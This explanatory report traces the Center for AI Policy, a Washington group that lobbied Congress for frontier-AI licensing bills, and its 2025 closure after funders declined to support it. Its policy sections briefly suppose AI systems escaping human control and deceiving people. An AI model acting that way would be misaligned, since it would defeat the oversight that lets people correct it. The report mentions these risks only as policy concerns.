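# The closure of the Center for AI Policy in 2025

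## What the Center for AI Policy was and what it did in Congress

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was an advocacy organisation in Washington, DC. From 2023 to 2025 it lobbied the United States Congress for a binding safety law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Its staff worried mainly about catastrophes, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, AI systems escaping human oversight, and humans gradually losing control over the economy. They wrote the full text of a bill, promoted it on Capitol Hill, and told policymakers openly that the risks included human extinction. CAIP never had more than ten full-time employees. It closed in mid-2025 for lack of money, as its technical content lead, Jakub Kraus, announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last regular issue of its newsletter.

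### Founding and strategy

CAIP began in June 2023 as four volunteers with no political experience, according to a May 2025 fundraising appeal by Jason Green-Lowe, who later became its executive director. The appeal remains the most detailed account of the group's work. Thomas Larsen, a former technical AI safety researcher, first led the group. Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had litigated product-safety cases, handled legislation, and Kraus ran operations. Its first funding came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors.

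In its launch announcement, the Center for AI Policy said it wanted to build a "stop button for AI" inside the US government, meaning the ability to stop AI development rather than an immediate stop. The founders believed that governments would probably have to hold back unsafe AI development for several years. To do that, officials would first need to secure the computing hardware, understand the risks and prepare to shut projects down. Writing in a personal capacity in *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, Larsen (2023) said he was not calling for a pause "right now" and that a pause would help only if governments used it to set up lasting rules.

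Green-Lowe took over after Larsen left. The staff stayed at five or fewer for most of the first year, reached ten in January 2025, and averaged about six over the group's life. He hired people who knew Congress, including a former legislative director to a Republican congressman and a former technology adviser to a Democratic congresswoman, and had them work with researchers who knew AI. Two lobbyists covered all 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

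Green-Lowe settled on Congress largely by elimination. A new president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Voluntary standards fail if a single company holds out, and Green-Lowe thought at least one would break its word under commercial pressure. States can pass binding laws, but Congress can override them, and he doubted that states could stand up to the companies anyway. By his figures, Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, compared with $20 million for the whole Civil Division of California's justice department. Congress very rarely repeals its own laws.

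It rarely passes them either, as Green-Lowe acknowledged. He set no date for success. The plan was to make CAIP's proposals familiar and respectable to staffers, so that a usable bill would be ready when a mass movement or an AI disaster finally pushed Congress to act. He thought the AI safety movement had wasted one such moment in spring 2023, when warnings from prominent AI figures alarmed Congress and nobody had a concrete bill to offer. In hindsight, the case for focusing on Congress looks mixed. States acted first, but their laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write recent and pending laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal statute and then bar states from adopting different rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

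CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a US nonprofit that may make lobbying its main activity. An ordinary American charity, a 501(c)(3), may do only limited lobbying and may not endorse candidates for office. CAIP endorsed two candidates. But a 501(c)(4) is harder to fund. Its donors get no tax deduction, and foundations, employers' matching schemes and donor-advised funds (accounts through which people give to charities) often cannot support one. A grantmaking charity that puts too much money into lobbying also risks its own charitable status. Tristan Williams, a research fellow at CAIP, estimated that these limits closed off about 38% of US giving. Green-Lowe accepted them because he thought a group that could not tell Congress exactly which law it wanted would probably not get that law passed.

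### The 2024 bill

CAIP published its first model legislation, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, on 9 April 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) summarised it as permits, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers and whistleblower protection, under a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint the agency's head, subject to Senate confirmation.

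The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published the most thorough public reading of the bill that month, going through it section by section in *RTFB*. The bill sorted AI systems into tiers, partly by the computation used in the final training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic.

| Tier | Systems covered | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | No capability likely to pose a major security risk; at first, anything below 10^24 FLOP | None |
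| Medium concern | At first, anything at or above 10^24 FLOP that did not belong in a higher tier | Register the training plan in advance; test every month |
| High concern | Any system with a capability that could pose a major security risk, or at or very near the frontier | Permits |
| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | Special deployment rules, due within 30 months |

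If a medium-concern system scored 80% during training on any of the benchmarks named in the bill, the developer had to stop, report the result and treat the system as high-concern from then on.

High-concern systems would need separate permits for the hardware, for training, for possessing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and for deployment. A substantial change to any of these would require a new application. A panel of three officials, drawn at random and helped by private technical evaluators, would score each application within 60 days. It would consider factors such as the developer's plan for detecting incidents, its security against theft, its evidence that the model was robustly aligned (that it would reliably do what its makers intended) and its reputation. A rejected developer could go to an appeals board and then to the courts. A developer who trained the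 model after a refusal would face 10 to 25 years in prison.

### The 2025 bill

CAIP replaced this with the Responsible AI Act of 2025 at the end of April 2025, a few weeks before it ran out of money. Green-Lowe described the new version as more Republican-friendly, with more work for private auditors and less for bureaucracy and administrative law. The Center for AI Policy (2025) said in its announcement that the bill exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, as well as narrow AI with limited applications. The bill still required covered companies to get a government permit before releasing a model, but it moved the detailed testing out of government. Independent auditors would certify that the safeguards were adequate, and a small federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would check their work and could refuse a permit.

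If a company spent $2 billion training a new general-purpose model, there would be a record of its chips before training started, because any wholesaler that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have to report it. If the company rented space in one of the largest data centres, the operator would have to verify the company's identity and meet minimum standards of physical and computer security. An independent auditor would examine the finished model. If the auditor found that the model gave useful help with making a pathogen, the company would add safeguards, and the auditor would test the model again and certify the result. The file would then go to the Frontier AI Administration, which could grant the permit, demand more safeguards, or block the release if it found the audit inadequate.

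A permit would not protect the company from lawsuits. If its model contributed to a catastrophe along with a careless plug-in maker and a reckless user, the company and the other two would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover full damages from any one of them. The company could not avoid liability by leaving the risky part to a partner with no assets. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf when a model created a major security risk, and groups of private victims could sue once their tangible losses reached $1 billion. If the model began to escape human control, the government could use emergency powers to step in at once, with compensation for innocent parties.

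The auditor matters most in this arrangement. Green-Lowe noted that some developers already hired outside evaluators, but an evaluator with no legal standing must accept whatever access the company offers, which was often a rushed look at a prototype. A legal duty to pass an audit would give the evaluator bargaining power. It would also give companies a motive to look for a lenient auditor, so the scheme depends on a federal office skilled enough to recognise a weak audit. CAIP proposed giving the office special powers to recruit technical staff quickly and pay them closer to market rates.

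The $1 billion line has its own weakness, because it exempts dangerous models that are trained cheaply. Jules Robins, one of the few people who read the 2024 bill in full and commented on it, had already warned of two related gaps. Developers might train a frontier model without gathering many specialised chips in one place, and a system built for a narrow purpose might develop broad abilities.

### Criticism and CAIP's replies

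Libertarians attacked the 2024 bill within days. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called it an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, meaning that people would need government approval before acting. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, criticized it at greater length in Reason, in an article titled *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar; many of its members work on AI risk, and Green-Lowe counted himself among them. Chilson wrote that the agency would regulate even weather forecasting and force open-source projects to identify their users, and that its administrator could unilaterally shut down the frontier industry for six months.

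In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe called this deeply misleading. He replied that benign systems such as weather models were exempt, that open-source projects would pay no application fees and would be treated fairly, and that the administrator's emergency powers would expire after two months unless the president approved them.

Zvi's reading of the bill on weather models falls between those of the two men. The bill listed weather forecasting, self-driving cars and search engines among the uses that qualified for a fast-track form of under two pages, so the burden was lighter than Chilson suggested, but developers still had to file a form. Chilson had the stronger argument on open models. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot trace its users, withdraw it or stop others from removing its safeguards. The bill scored applicants on those points, and a fee waiver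 would not have changed the score. Zvi, who favoured strict rules, concluded that no open high-concern model could pass if officials took the scoring seriously.

Green-Lowe's letter also did not address the clauses that tried to shield the agency from Congress and the courts. One would have let the agency treat a rule that Congress had struck down as new if a single material threshold or consequence differed by 20%. Zvi wanted that clause removed. He otherwise thought the bill was serious and carefully drafted, but that it left too much to official discretion. He objected that a company might spend heavily on a model without knowing what score would get it approved, and that because reputation counted, an administration could shut out newcomers or people it disliked. He also thought the 10^24 threshold was too low. The billion-dollar exemption and the private auditors of 2025 partly addressed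 such complaints, though the government kept the final say over release.

Some people who shared CAIP's fears thought its bill was too weak and asked why it didn't seek a ban on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Green-Lowe granted that a global moratorium would probably protect people better, if anyone could enact and enforce it. But he wrote that congressional staffers responded to talk of a ban with "blank stares" and ended the meeting, whereas they invited CAIP back when it talked about mandatory audits. He added that a government that wanted a pause tomorrow would not know who owned the chips or which models counted as advanced, and that CAIP's bill would start collecting that information now.

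Some on the other side asked why CAIP did not stick to bills with a real chance of passing, such as those giving more money to NIST, the federal standards agency. CAIP did endorse such bills, but Green-Lowe thought they already had broad support and would pass whenever Congress turned to AI, with or without CAIP, and that other groups specialised in them. Very few organisations would openly ask for mandatory rules.

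CAIP was not quite consistent about how much its bill would achieve. Its web page *Model Legislation* (2025) presents the bill as something like the minimum needed for "a reasonable shot at survival". Green-Lowe, writing for readers who already took the risk seriously, called the audits marginally helpful and said they could not permanently prevent anyone from deploying superintelligence. Both statements may be sincere, since the minimum needed may still not be enough. But a staffer who read only the web page would have expected the law to do much more.

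### The record in Congress

By Green-Lowe's count, CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and appeared in 46 mainstream media pieces by May 2025. With a staff of about six, it had also published 122 blog posts and 14 research papers and made 13 administrative filings.

Green-Lowe also wrote that CAIP met about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. But 406 meetings in just under two years is a little more than fifty a quarter, and Congress has 535 members. The two statements are consistent only if he meant a small group of staffers on the important committees and in the most interested offices. Those may well be the people who matter most for AI policy, though they do not represent most congressional offices.

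The best-known event held by the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) took place on 24 February 2025 in the Rayburn House Office Building. Teams from 14 universities demonstrated AI risks to congressional staffers and to Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, who toured the exhibits for half an hour. Visitors tried tools that designed new viruses, faked voices and misrepresented drone deployments, according to its *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*. CAIP said it was confident that the day would help move Congress to legislate. It later expanded the student network behind the event to 25 colleges and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn, but it closed before then.

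There is much less evidence that this work had an effect, and nearly all of it comes from CAIP. The strongest is its claim that three congressional offices accepted its changes to bills they were drafting. Green-Lowe gave examples of these changes, such as widening a safety office's powers or protecting its officials' financial independence. He withheld the names of the offices, citing Washington custom, so outsiders cannot check the claim. None of the three bills passed. He reasonably blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, but CAIP's changes to those bills still never took effect.

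CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. One of the bills was the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, led by Senator Mitt Romney. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, CAIP welcomed it as the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. Kraus listed eight endorsed bills in the final newsletter, and Congress had passed none of them by then.

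CAIP was the only organisation listed in support of a bill to spend $5 million on ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are. The bill was meant to address the risk that a terrorist could use AI to design a dangerous sequence and then order it by post. It was cheap and relatively uncontroversial, and Green-Lowe found it absurd that nobody else endorsed it. He argued that when no advocate backs such a bill, members of Congress conclude that experts do not take the risk seriously. Without CAIP the bill would have had no listed endorsers, though it is unclear whether the endorsement changed any votes.

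The remaining evidence is suggestive at most. Representative Tom Kean Jr., one of the two candidates CAIP endorsed, later wrote to AI company chiefs in language that echoed CAIP's candidate survey. Several offices invited CAIP to propose AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen. A government relations professional who had met Green-Lowe but never worked with CAIP called his team strong and experienced. However, according to the forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Politico Pro covered the 2024 bill on the day it came out and noted that it had no congressional sponsors. Green-Lowe's list of achievements a year later did not mention a sponsor.

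After the closure, Williams conceded that CAIP does not really know what impact it had. He described it as an organisation built for future impact, whose relationships would have been useful at a critical moment. This is a reasonable way to run a lobbying group, but after two years it is very hard to distinguish such a group from one that is making no progress.

The mood in Washington changed about a year after CAIP closed. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a marked shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced the Mythos model and its unprecedented cyber capabilities. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have since introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make large developers publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly independent audits (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce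 Committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*), and in late 2026 the United States still has no binding federal safety statute for frontier AI.

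## How the money ran out and the public appeal for more

When the Center for AI Policy announced its launch in 2023, it had its first grant and some private donations but already described itself as "funding constrained". Fundraising was easier in 2024, when Green-Lowe recalled several donors writing six-figure cheques after a single half-hour video call. He estimated that it took him about 80 hours to find and recruit a new employee and about one hour to raise the money for that person's annual salary. He hired suitable people as quickly as he could find them.

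This easy period seems to have been short, judging by CAIP's own figures. In early May 2025 it asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. Its appeal, *Support CAIP’s 3-month project on reducing chem-bio AI risk*, listed $288,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), $250,000 from one private donor and $7,000 in smaller gifts over the previous 12 months. Nearly all of this $545,000 came from two sources, and the total was about 30% of CAIP's stated annual budget of $1.8 million. If the list is complete, most of the cheques that Green-Lowe remembered must have arrived before May 2024, a year before the crisis. CAIP then relied partly on that money while it kept hiring.

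CAIP also had some warning. In late 2024 it wrote in an earlier Manifund appeal, *Support CAIP's Advocacy Work in 2025*, that the funds it had secured could last through the first quarter of 2025. With 11 days left, the appeal was still $20,000 short of its minimum goal. One supporter, Michael Dickens, praised CAIP in the comments but said his budget was too limited for him to donate. The appeal probably failed, since Green-Lowe later listed Manifund among the places where he had sought money without success. CAIP's staff still grew to ten in January 2025.

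Green-Lowe denied that the deficit came from bad planning. He wrote that he had chosen a modest team for the money that seemed to be available in 2024, and that funding then fell by more than half in 2025. Funders he had counted on turned CAIP down or stopped replying. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then the largest AI safety funder, was one of those that declined. The refusals may well have surprised him, but ten salaries depended on a handful of donors giving again, and by late 2024 he knew CAIP had only a few months' money in hand. After the closure, Williams reported in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* that several people had named hiring too quickly as CAIP's most significant mistake, though their concern was that people were in the wrong jobs, not the cost.

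### One month of runway

In May 2025, Green-Lowe put CAIP's bare minimum budget at $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month. CAIP had about $150,000 in cash, enough for 34 days, but some of it had to cover unused holiday pay, unforeseen bills and an orderly shutdown. He expected to lay off the whole team at the end of the month unless new money came in.

About 93% of the budget paid for the salaries and health insurance of ten employees, or nearly $150,000 each. Events took about 3%, office space 2% and other administration 2%. Green-Lowe said the salaries were already well below the market rate for such experienced staff in Washington. CAIP had tried offering less in 2024, but the candidates it attracted "tended to have serious and obvious problems".

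Green-Lowe also argued that CAIP could not do its work with fewer people. Its two lobbyists already had to cover all of Congress, and they relied on a policy expert, a technical expert, two organisers and a communications director. Somebody also had to manage the team and run the office. When CAIP had left some of these jobs unfilled in the past, congressional offices asked which part of the public it represented and whom it had consulted about its bill, and it lost credibility when it had no good answer. He thought dropping the fundraiser would be short-sighted, because the fundraiser would normally bring in more than the post cost. CAIP could have done without its part-time junior researcher, but that would have saved very little.

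CAIP's history counts against this argument, since a team that averaged about six people had produced the record Green-Lowe cited in the appeal. That same month, CAIP wrote on Manifund that without more money it would have to "downsize" and slow down considerably, though it also called Manifund's support a lifeline that would help it stay open.

By then, though, downsizing would not have saved CAIP. Half the team would have used up the $150,000 in a little over two months, and Green-Lowe did not expect any SFF money before September or October. To last until October, CAIP would have had to cut spending to about $30,000 a month, enough for two people. Cuts would have helped much more the previous winter, when it was still hiring.

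Green-Lowe named five places from which significant money might still come that year.

| Possible source | Obstacle | When money might come |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants | Very strong competition | After a decision in June |
| SFF | New limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) organisations | September or October |
| Siegel Foundation | Early talks only; it had not agreed to accept an application | Towards the end of 2025 |
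| A private donor | The pledge was for a separate charity, which the US tax agency had not yet approved | After approval, with no date |
| Manifund | Dozens of competing projects | Once pledges reached $50,000 |

Even if all five had paid nearly the most he could reasonably hope for, CAIP would barely have covered its costs for the year and would have started 2026 with no reserves.

The separate charity would have been a 501(c)(3). Green-Lowe thought that about 40% of CAIP's work met the stricter rules for such charities, and he wanted the new organisation to pay for that part. A donor had pledged money for it, but CAIP could not use the pledge while the tax agency delayed.

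The Manifund request was for a three-month campaign to persuade Congress to act on the risk that AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. With $50,000, CAIP would have held a briefing on Capitol Hill and a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency. With $400,000, it would have run the full campaign. That was CAIP's entire minimum budget for three months and would have covered the core staff's salaries, so the project was also a way of keeping the organisation open. By August 2025 the project had raised $100, according to Manifund's *Biosecurity* page. CAIP's balance on the site was still zero that December, according to its Manifund profile, *Center for AI Policy*.

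None of the other four sources provided enough in time to keep the staff employed. Williams, who looked through funders' published grants after the closure, found that the Future of Life Institute did not seem to fund 501(c)(4) groups normally, although it had recently made an exception for Encode, another advocacy organisation. Money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) would have come too late. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) also describes a boost for applicants who agreed to take some or all of their grant as a match for outside donations, but a group that was losing its other donors could hardly count on raising much to match.

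### The appeal and its readers

Green-Lowe published his appeal on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites popular with people who worry about AI risk. He wrote that CAIP would have to shut down unless it found more funding within 30 days. Readers could give up to $10,000 through CAIP's website, and he asked anyone considering a larger donation to write to him.

Green-Lowe planned the appeal as the first of six posts, but the series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, grew to seven. The later posts argued that the AI safety movement should spend more on advocacy in general. He hoped they would persuade even readers who did not want to fund CAIP.

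In the comments on *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)*, one reader set out the case for and against giving. The reader thought that US regulation and international treaties were the best ways to keep AI safe, and that somebody had to write and promote model laws. The reader knew of only one other organisation that had written any, and thought similar groups were less short of money.

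The reader also worried that the big funders might know of some failing that outsiders could not see, though the reader's best guess was that they were too timid about politics. CAIP might also close anyway, in which case the donation would achieve nothing. If it survived but could not shrink, it might soon be in the same trouble again. The reader slept on it and gave $10,000.

On a budget of $1.6 million a year, CAIP spent about $4,400 a day, so this gift paid for a little over two days. Another reader reported giving $30,000, enough for about a week.

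A third reader found CAIP's proposals compelling but did not want to donate alone. Relationships in Washington take years to build, so a donation would be worth much more if CAIP lasted. The reader suggested a "compact" in which nobody paid unless the total reached a set amount. Green-Lowe pointed out that Manifund already worked this way, since CAIP would receive nothing there unless it raised $50,000, and he offered to run a similar campaign with a higher minimum. But $50,000 would have funded CAIP for only 11 days, so donors still would not have known that CAIP would survive if it reached that minimum.

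As a 501(c)(3), Manifund could also pass only a limited amount of money to lobbying groups, a representative explained in the comments. It was happy to set aside at least $50,000 of that allowance for CAIP if donors gave that much, but was not sure it could handle the full $400,000. Green-Lowe told readers that direct donations were slightly more useful to CAIP anyway. If the two large donors had pledged their $40,000 through Manifund instead, the project would still have missed its minimum by almost $10,000.

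Other readers held back because so many well-informed funders had already refused, and some asked why CAIP had waited so long to write. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that only two of CAIP's listed staff had ever posted there and that the organisation's achievements were hard to verify. The commenter argued that an organisation that needed more than $1 million a year should have kept the community informed all along, and that it would be "very weird" if a request for $1.6 million from a new account worked.

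Green-Lowe replied that CAIP perhaps should have posted earlier. He had not expected to raise much from the public and asked only as a last resort, when institutional money unexpectedly ran out. But he objected to the suggestion that CAIP had kept quiet. It published a weekly newsletter, sent donors a detailed annual report and held events that anyone could attend. He reminded the commenter that they had met at a conference in October 2023, and that at the commenter's request he had later sent a 15-page estimate of how much CAIP's work reduced the risk of catastrophe. The commenter accepted that the original message might have been too harsh.

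The criticism seems fair when applied to the forums. CAIP had kept individual donors informed and had asked the public for money on Manifund months earlier, but many forum readers were seeing its record for the first time and had less than a month to check it. An earlier post would have given them more time and might have raised more money. It probably would not have made up for the loss of the institutional funders, because the two large gifts together came to only 2.5% of a year's budget.

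### The closure and what remained

Some staff, with Green-Lowe's encouragement, were looking for other jobs by the time the appeal came out. The communications director, Marc Ross, had already left to write a book on globalization. In the final newsletter, Kraus listed what his colleagues had completed in their "last normal week". Claudia Wilson, a policy analyst, had finished an estimate of what CAIP's model legislation would cost the government and companies. Joe Kwon had published an article urging AI companies to adopt shared, transparent ways of evaluating their models. Kraus wrote that new donations might still revive CAIP, and that he hoped to keep publishing similar analyses in a personal capacity.

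The appeal failed, and the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) says on its donation page that it ceased most of its active operations as of June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. In August 2026 the page still described CAIP as a 501(c)(4) that accepted donations and named Green-Lowe as its executive director. A small reserve allowed it to review important federal bills in confidence and to support the Policy Advocacy Network, its network of student groups. CAIP said that to restart active work it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, a minimum of about $900,000, which is well above what it had raised in the whole year before the appeal.

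Williams spent some of his last days at CAIP compiling internal documents for anyone who wanted to found a successor. He offered to introduce potential founders to his former colleagues, and several of those he consulted were excited by the idea of a "CAIP 2.0". He also decided to give part of his donations to the Secure AI Project, which works on AI safety bills in state legislatures, and to save another part to help start new advocacy groups.

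## Why the funders said no

Green-Lowe published the refusals in June 2025, in the seventh and last post of his series. A week earlier he had sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders of AI safety: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and SFF. Several corrected factual errors, but none seems to have published its own account of its decision, so most of what outsiders know comes from a disappointed applicant. However, he quoted the messages from Open Philanthropy and Longview at length, so readers can compare his complaints with those funders' own words.

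### What the funders wrote

Open Philanthropy gave the most detailed answer. It thought highly of CAIP's policy development and appreciated its communications and its traction with policymakers. It declined to fund CAIP because it thought the group's counterfactual impact (what it achieved that would not have happened otherwise) did not meet an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. It said money for such groups was scarce because they raise "heightened sensitivities" and get worse tax treatment, and that several good ones were now competing for it.

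It also had doubts about CAIP in particular. It thought CAIP could develop detailed policy ideas and, to some extent, educate policymakers, and that it had begun to build grassroots support, but an ordinary charity could do all of those things. It was less sure of CAIP's "political aptitudes", and it found the lobbying record "better than we initially thought" but still not strong enough. This was quite a serious criticism from CAIP's largest potential funder, because CAIP had accepted the drawbacks of being a 501(c)(4) so that it could lobby freely.

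Longview, which advises donors, wrote that it knew of more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. It did not expect to find money for CAIP in the next few months, and probably not before the end of the year. It also wrote that CAIP was "doing good work" and offered to reconsider CAIP if it survived. Macroscopic Ventures wrote only that it had talked to its advisers and decided against a grant.

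LTFF sent a form rejection in March 2024, saying it had too many applications to give feedback. A year later Green-Lowe offered to meet the fund's manager in California, but the email went to a spam folder, and nobody noticed until LTFF was reviewing Green-Lowe's draft. He had also approached other people at the fund. One had a general feeling that political advocacy was unpromising and that CAIP was not getting the results he wanted. This person repeatedly offered to write up his objections but never did. Another said he knew too little about CAIP to have a strong view.

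In April 2025 a third LTFF manager gave Green-Lowe a more definite objection. The manager thought CAIP was blurring the problem of unreliable AI in critical systems with the separate problem of AI that deceives people and wipes out humanity. He worried that CAIP had given up honesty for political influence, or soon would. Green-Lowe cited three recent articles in which CAIP openly discussed its fears about extinction, but the manager did not respond to them directly.

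If the manager meant that CAIP hid its main concern, those articles show otherwise. He had a better case if he meant that CAIP gave it too little emphasis. CAIP held briefings on subjects such as AI and music or AI and education, mainly to meet new staffers. Green-Lowe thought that looking closely at any aspect of AI usually revealed some of the larger dangers, but a staffer who came to hear about music might easily have missed them.

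Unlike the other funders, SFF had given CAIP money. It passes on anonymous comments from its recommenders, who advise it on grants. One admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Another said that too many excellent US policy organisations had applied to fund them all. Some thought other groups had done more to change policy, but did not name the changes.

### How this compares with the May appeal

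In his May appeal, Green-Lowe listed eight funders and donors that had turned CAIP down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and LTFF. He wrote that none had any "specific critiques" they were able to share. He said they had preferred other opportunities, lost faith in politics as a way to make AI safer, or heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding.

This describes Longview, Macroscopic and LTFF's form letter fairly well. It also matches the SFF recommender who relied on Washington contacts, although SFF was not on the list. It does not describe Open Philanthropy's answer well. Green-Lowe published that message without a date, but he wrote elsewhere in the series that Open Philanthropy finalised its decision shortly before hiring a governance expert in April 2025, so he very probably knew of its doubts when he wrote the appeal in May. The LTFF manager had also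 raised his objection in April.

Green-Lowe seems to have meant something narrower by "specific". In the comments he wrote that if a funder had named people CAIP had offended, or explained why its proposals were unrealistic, he would probably have accepted the judgement. No funder had done so, and the messages he published contain no mention of a botched meeting or an angry congressional office. Still, the largest funder in the field had questioned CAIP's political skill, and someone deciding whether to give $10,000 would have wanted to know that. In a reply to one commenter, Green-Lowe said that a major donor was trying to measure counterfactual impact, but he did not mention these doubts.

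### CAIP's own mistakes

When Williams began writing about the closure, he believed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy. Several people familiar with AI safety funding told him that CAIP's own shortcomings mattered more, and he came to partly agree. Hasty hiring had left CAIP short of important skills, such as technical expertise. A restructuring helped in some ways, but some staff remained in roles that did not suit their backgrounds.

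He also wrote that CAIP lacked a clear direction and its staff came to disagree about how to pursue its mission. This weakened its advocacy and contributed to the early departure of two founding members. Williams said he would not blame a funder who counted that against CAIP.

This explanation is the closest to Open Philanthropy's own words, which described CAIP's strengths and weaknesses as "an imperfect match for its activities". Green-Lowe had a partial answer. Much of the volunteer team left soon after he and the first other professionals arrived, and he then had to draft legislation, manage the staff and recruit more people. Until October 2024 he also wrote all the funding applications. By 2025 everyone on the government relations team had worked on Capitol Hill for at least ten years. A funder that had formed its opinion a year earlier might have been judging a much weaker organisation.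 Open Philanthropy had at least raised its opinion of CAIP, though outsiders can't tell whether it had raised it enough.

Larsen left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after he helped start CAIP. One commenter on the appeal suspected that his departure was why funders had said no, since Larsen was well connected in AI safety and donors had probably given because they knew and trusted him. Another replied that if so, funders trusted individuals far too much and institutions far too little. Green-Lowe agreed, saying that Larsen had lost interest mostly for private reasons and that the funders had given this far too much weight.

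But Green-Lowe had given a fuller account in the same discussion, in which Larsen's reasons do not sound mostly private. Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, and he thought CAIP was not powerful enough to succeed in the short time left before superintelligence. He also wanted to do research, writing and forecasting, which CAIP did not need much of day to day. Apart from that last preference, these were judgements about CAIP's chances from the man who had led it, and a funder could reasonably take them seriously. Green-Lowe agreed that CAIP would most likely fail, but thought it was worth trying because so much was at stake.

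The timing only partly fits this explanation. Most of the large donations seem to have arrived before Larsen left or soon afterwards, but LTFF had already rejected CAIP in March 2024, and SFF still gave it money in the year after May 2024.

### Press coverage and ties to AI companies

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) described this in Fortune as covert influence by an organisation with billionaire backers and ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. A few months later Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that CAIP and the Center for AI Safety had both registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and that each had spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year.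 Critics said the talk of extinction was a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition.

The government relations professional who praised CAIP's team thought such coverage had made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work, but did not know whether it had affected CAIP's funders. Open Philanthropy's remark about "heightened sensitivities" is consistent with the idea, but it applied to all 501(c)(4) groups.

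The dates do not fit very well, because Politico's articles appeared before or during the period when Green-Lowe found money easy to raise, and he believed that journalists had become much friendlier by 2025. Donors may still have faced political danger. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, but that was in November, months after CAIP closed. Another commenter thought it would have been a mistake to withdraw over one or two hostile articles, since anyone who lobbies on an important subject should expect some.

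Other commenters suspected a conflict of interest. One wrote under the appeal that most big funders had invested in AI companies or had close ties to people who had, so the better a group was at slowing AI down, the harder it would be for it to raise money. Another, under Williams's post, pointed to Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, and Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder, who is married to Anthropic's president. Critics in Politico suspected almost the reverse, that billionaires were paying for lobbying because it would help the leading companies.

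Both people who raised the suspicion qualified it. The first was not confident that it explained CAIP's difficulties and noted, as a counterexample, that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had helped fund CAIP. The second did not think anyone was acting out of greed, only that organisations tend to choose people who sincerely share their leaders' outlook. Williams doubted that profit played a part. He thought some important funders trusted AI companies to act responsibly and so considered it too early to lobby for strict rules.

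Nothing in the published messages supports the suspicion, but a bias that people don't notice in themselves would not show up there. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another 501(c)(4) that lobbies on AI, so it was willing to fund some lobbying. But that group focused on more moderate bills, so the grant doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy would have backed a licensing law.

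### What outsiders could infer

Many forum readers could not judge any of this, so they looked at the refusals themselves. One commenter described the problem as adverse selection, the tendency for offers that well-informed people have turned down to be worse than they look. Funders usually know more than the public, but they have strong reasons not to criticise an applicant openly, and their sources often want to stay anonymous. If every major funder has turned down a prominent organisation, there is probably a reason, even if it is not public.

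The commenter listed four circumstances in which giving might still make sense:

- The donor is confident that the project can do little harm, which seemed doubtful for political advocacy.
- The donor has a decent idea of why the funders declined, and disagrees.
- The donor thinks so little of the funders that their refusal hardly matters.
- The donor knows enough to judge the case, and the funders do not know much more.

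The commenter also doubted that the funders had declined merely because politics was awkward for them. The funders could have quietly referred CAIP to private donors who tolerate a good deal of risk. They could also have said publicly that CAIP did good work, as one grantmaker had done for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong.

Green-Lowe could not explain the refusals either. He wrote that he was still confused after several conversations and emails. If funders were multiplying the value of a law by its chance of passing, he did not see why they would rate CAIP poorly, since its bill was less likely to pass than others but would do much more good. The commenter replied that the funders could see this argument too and had still said no.

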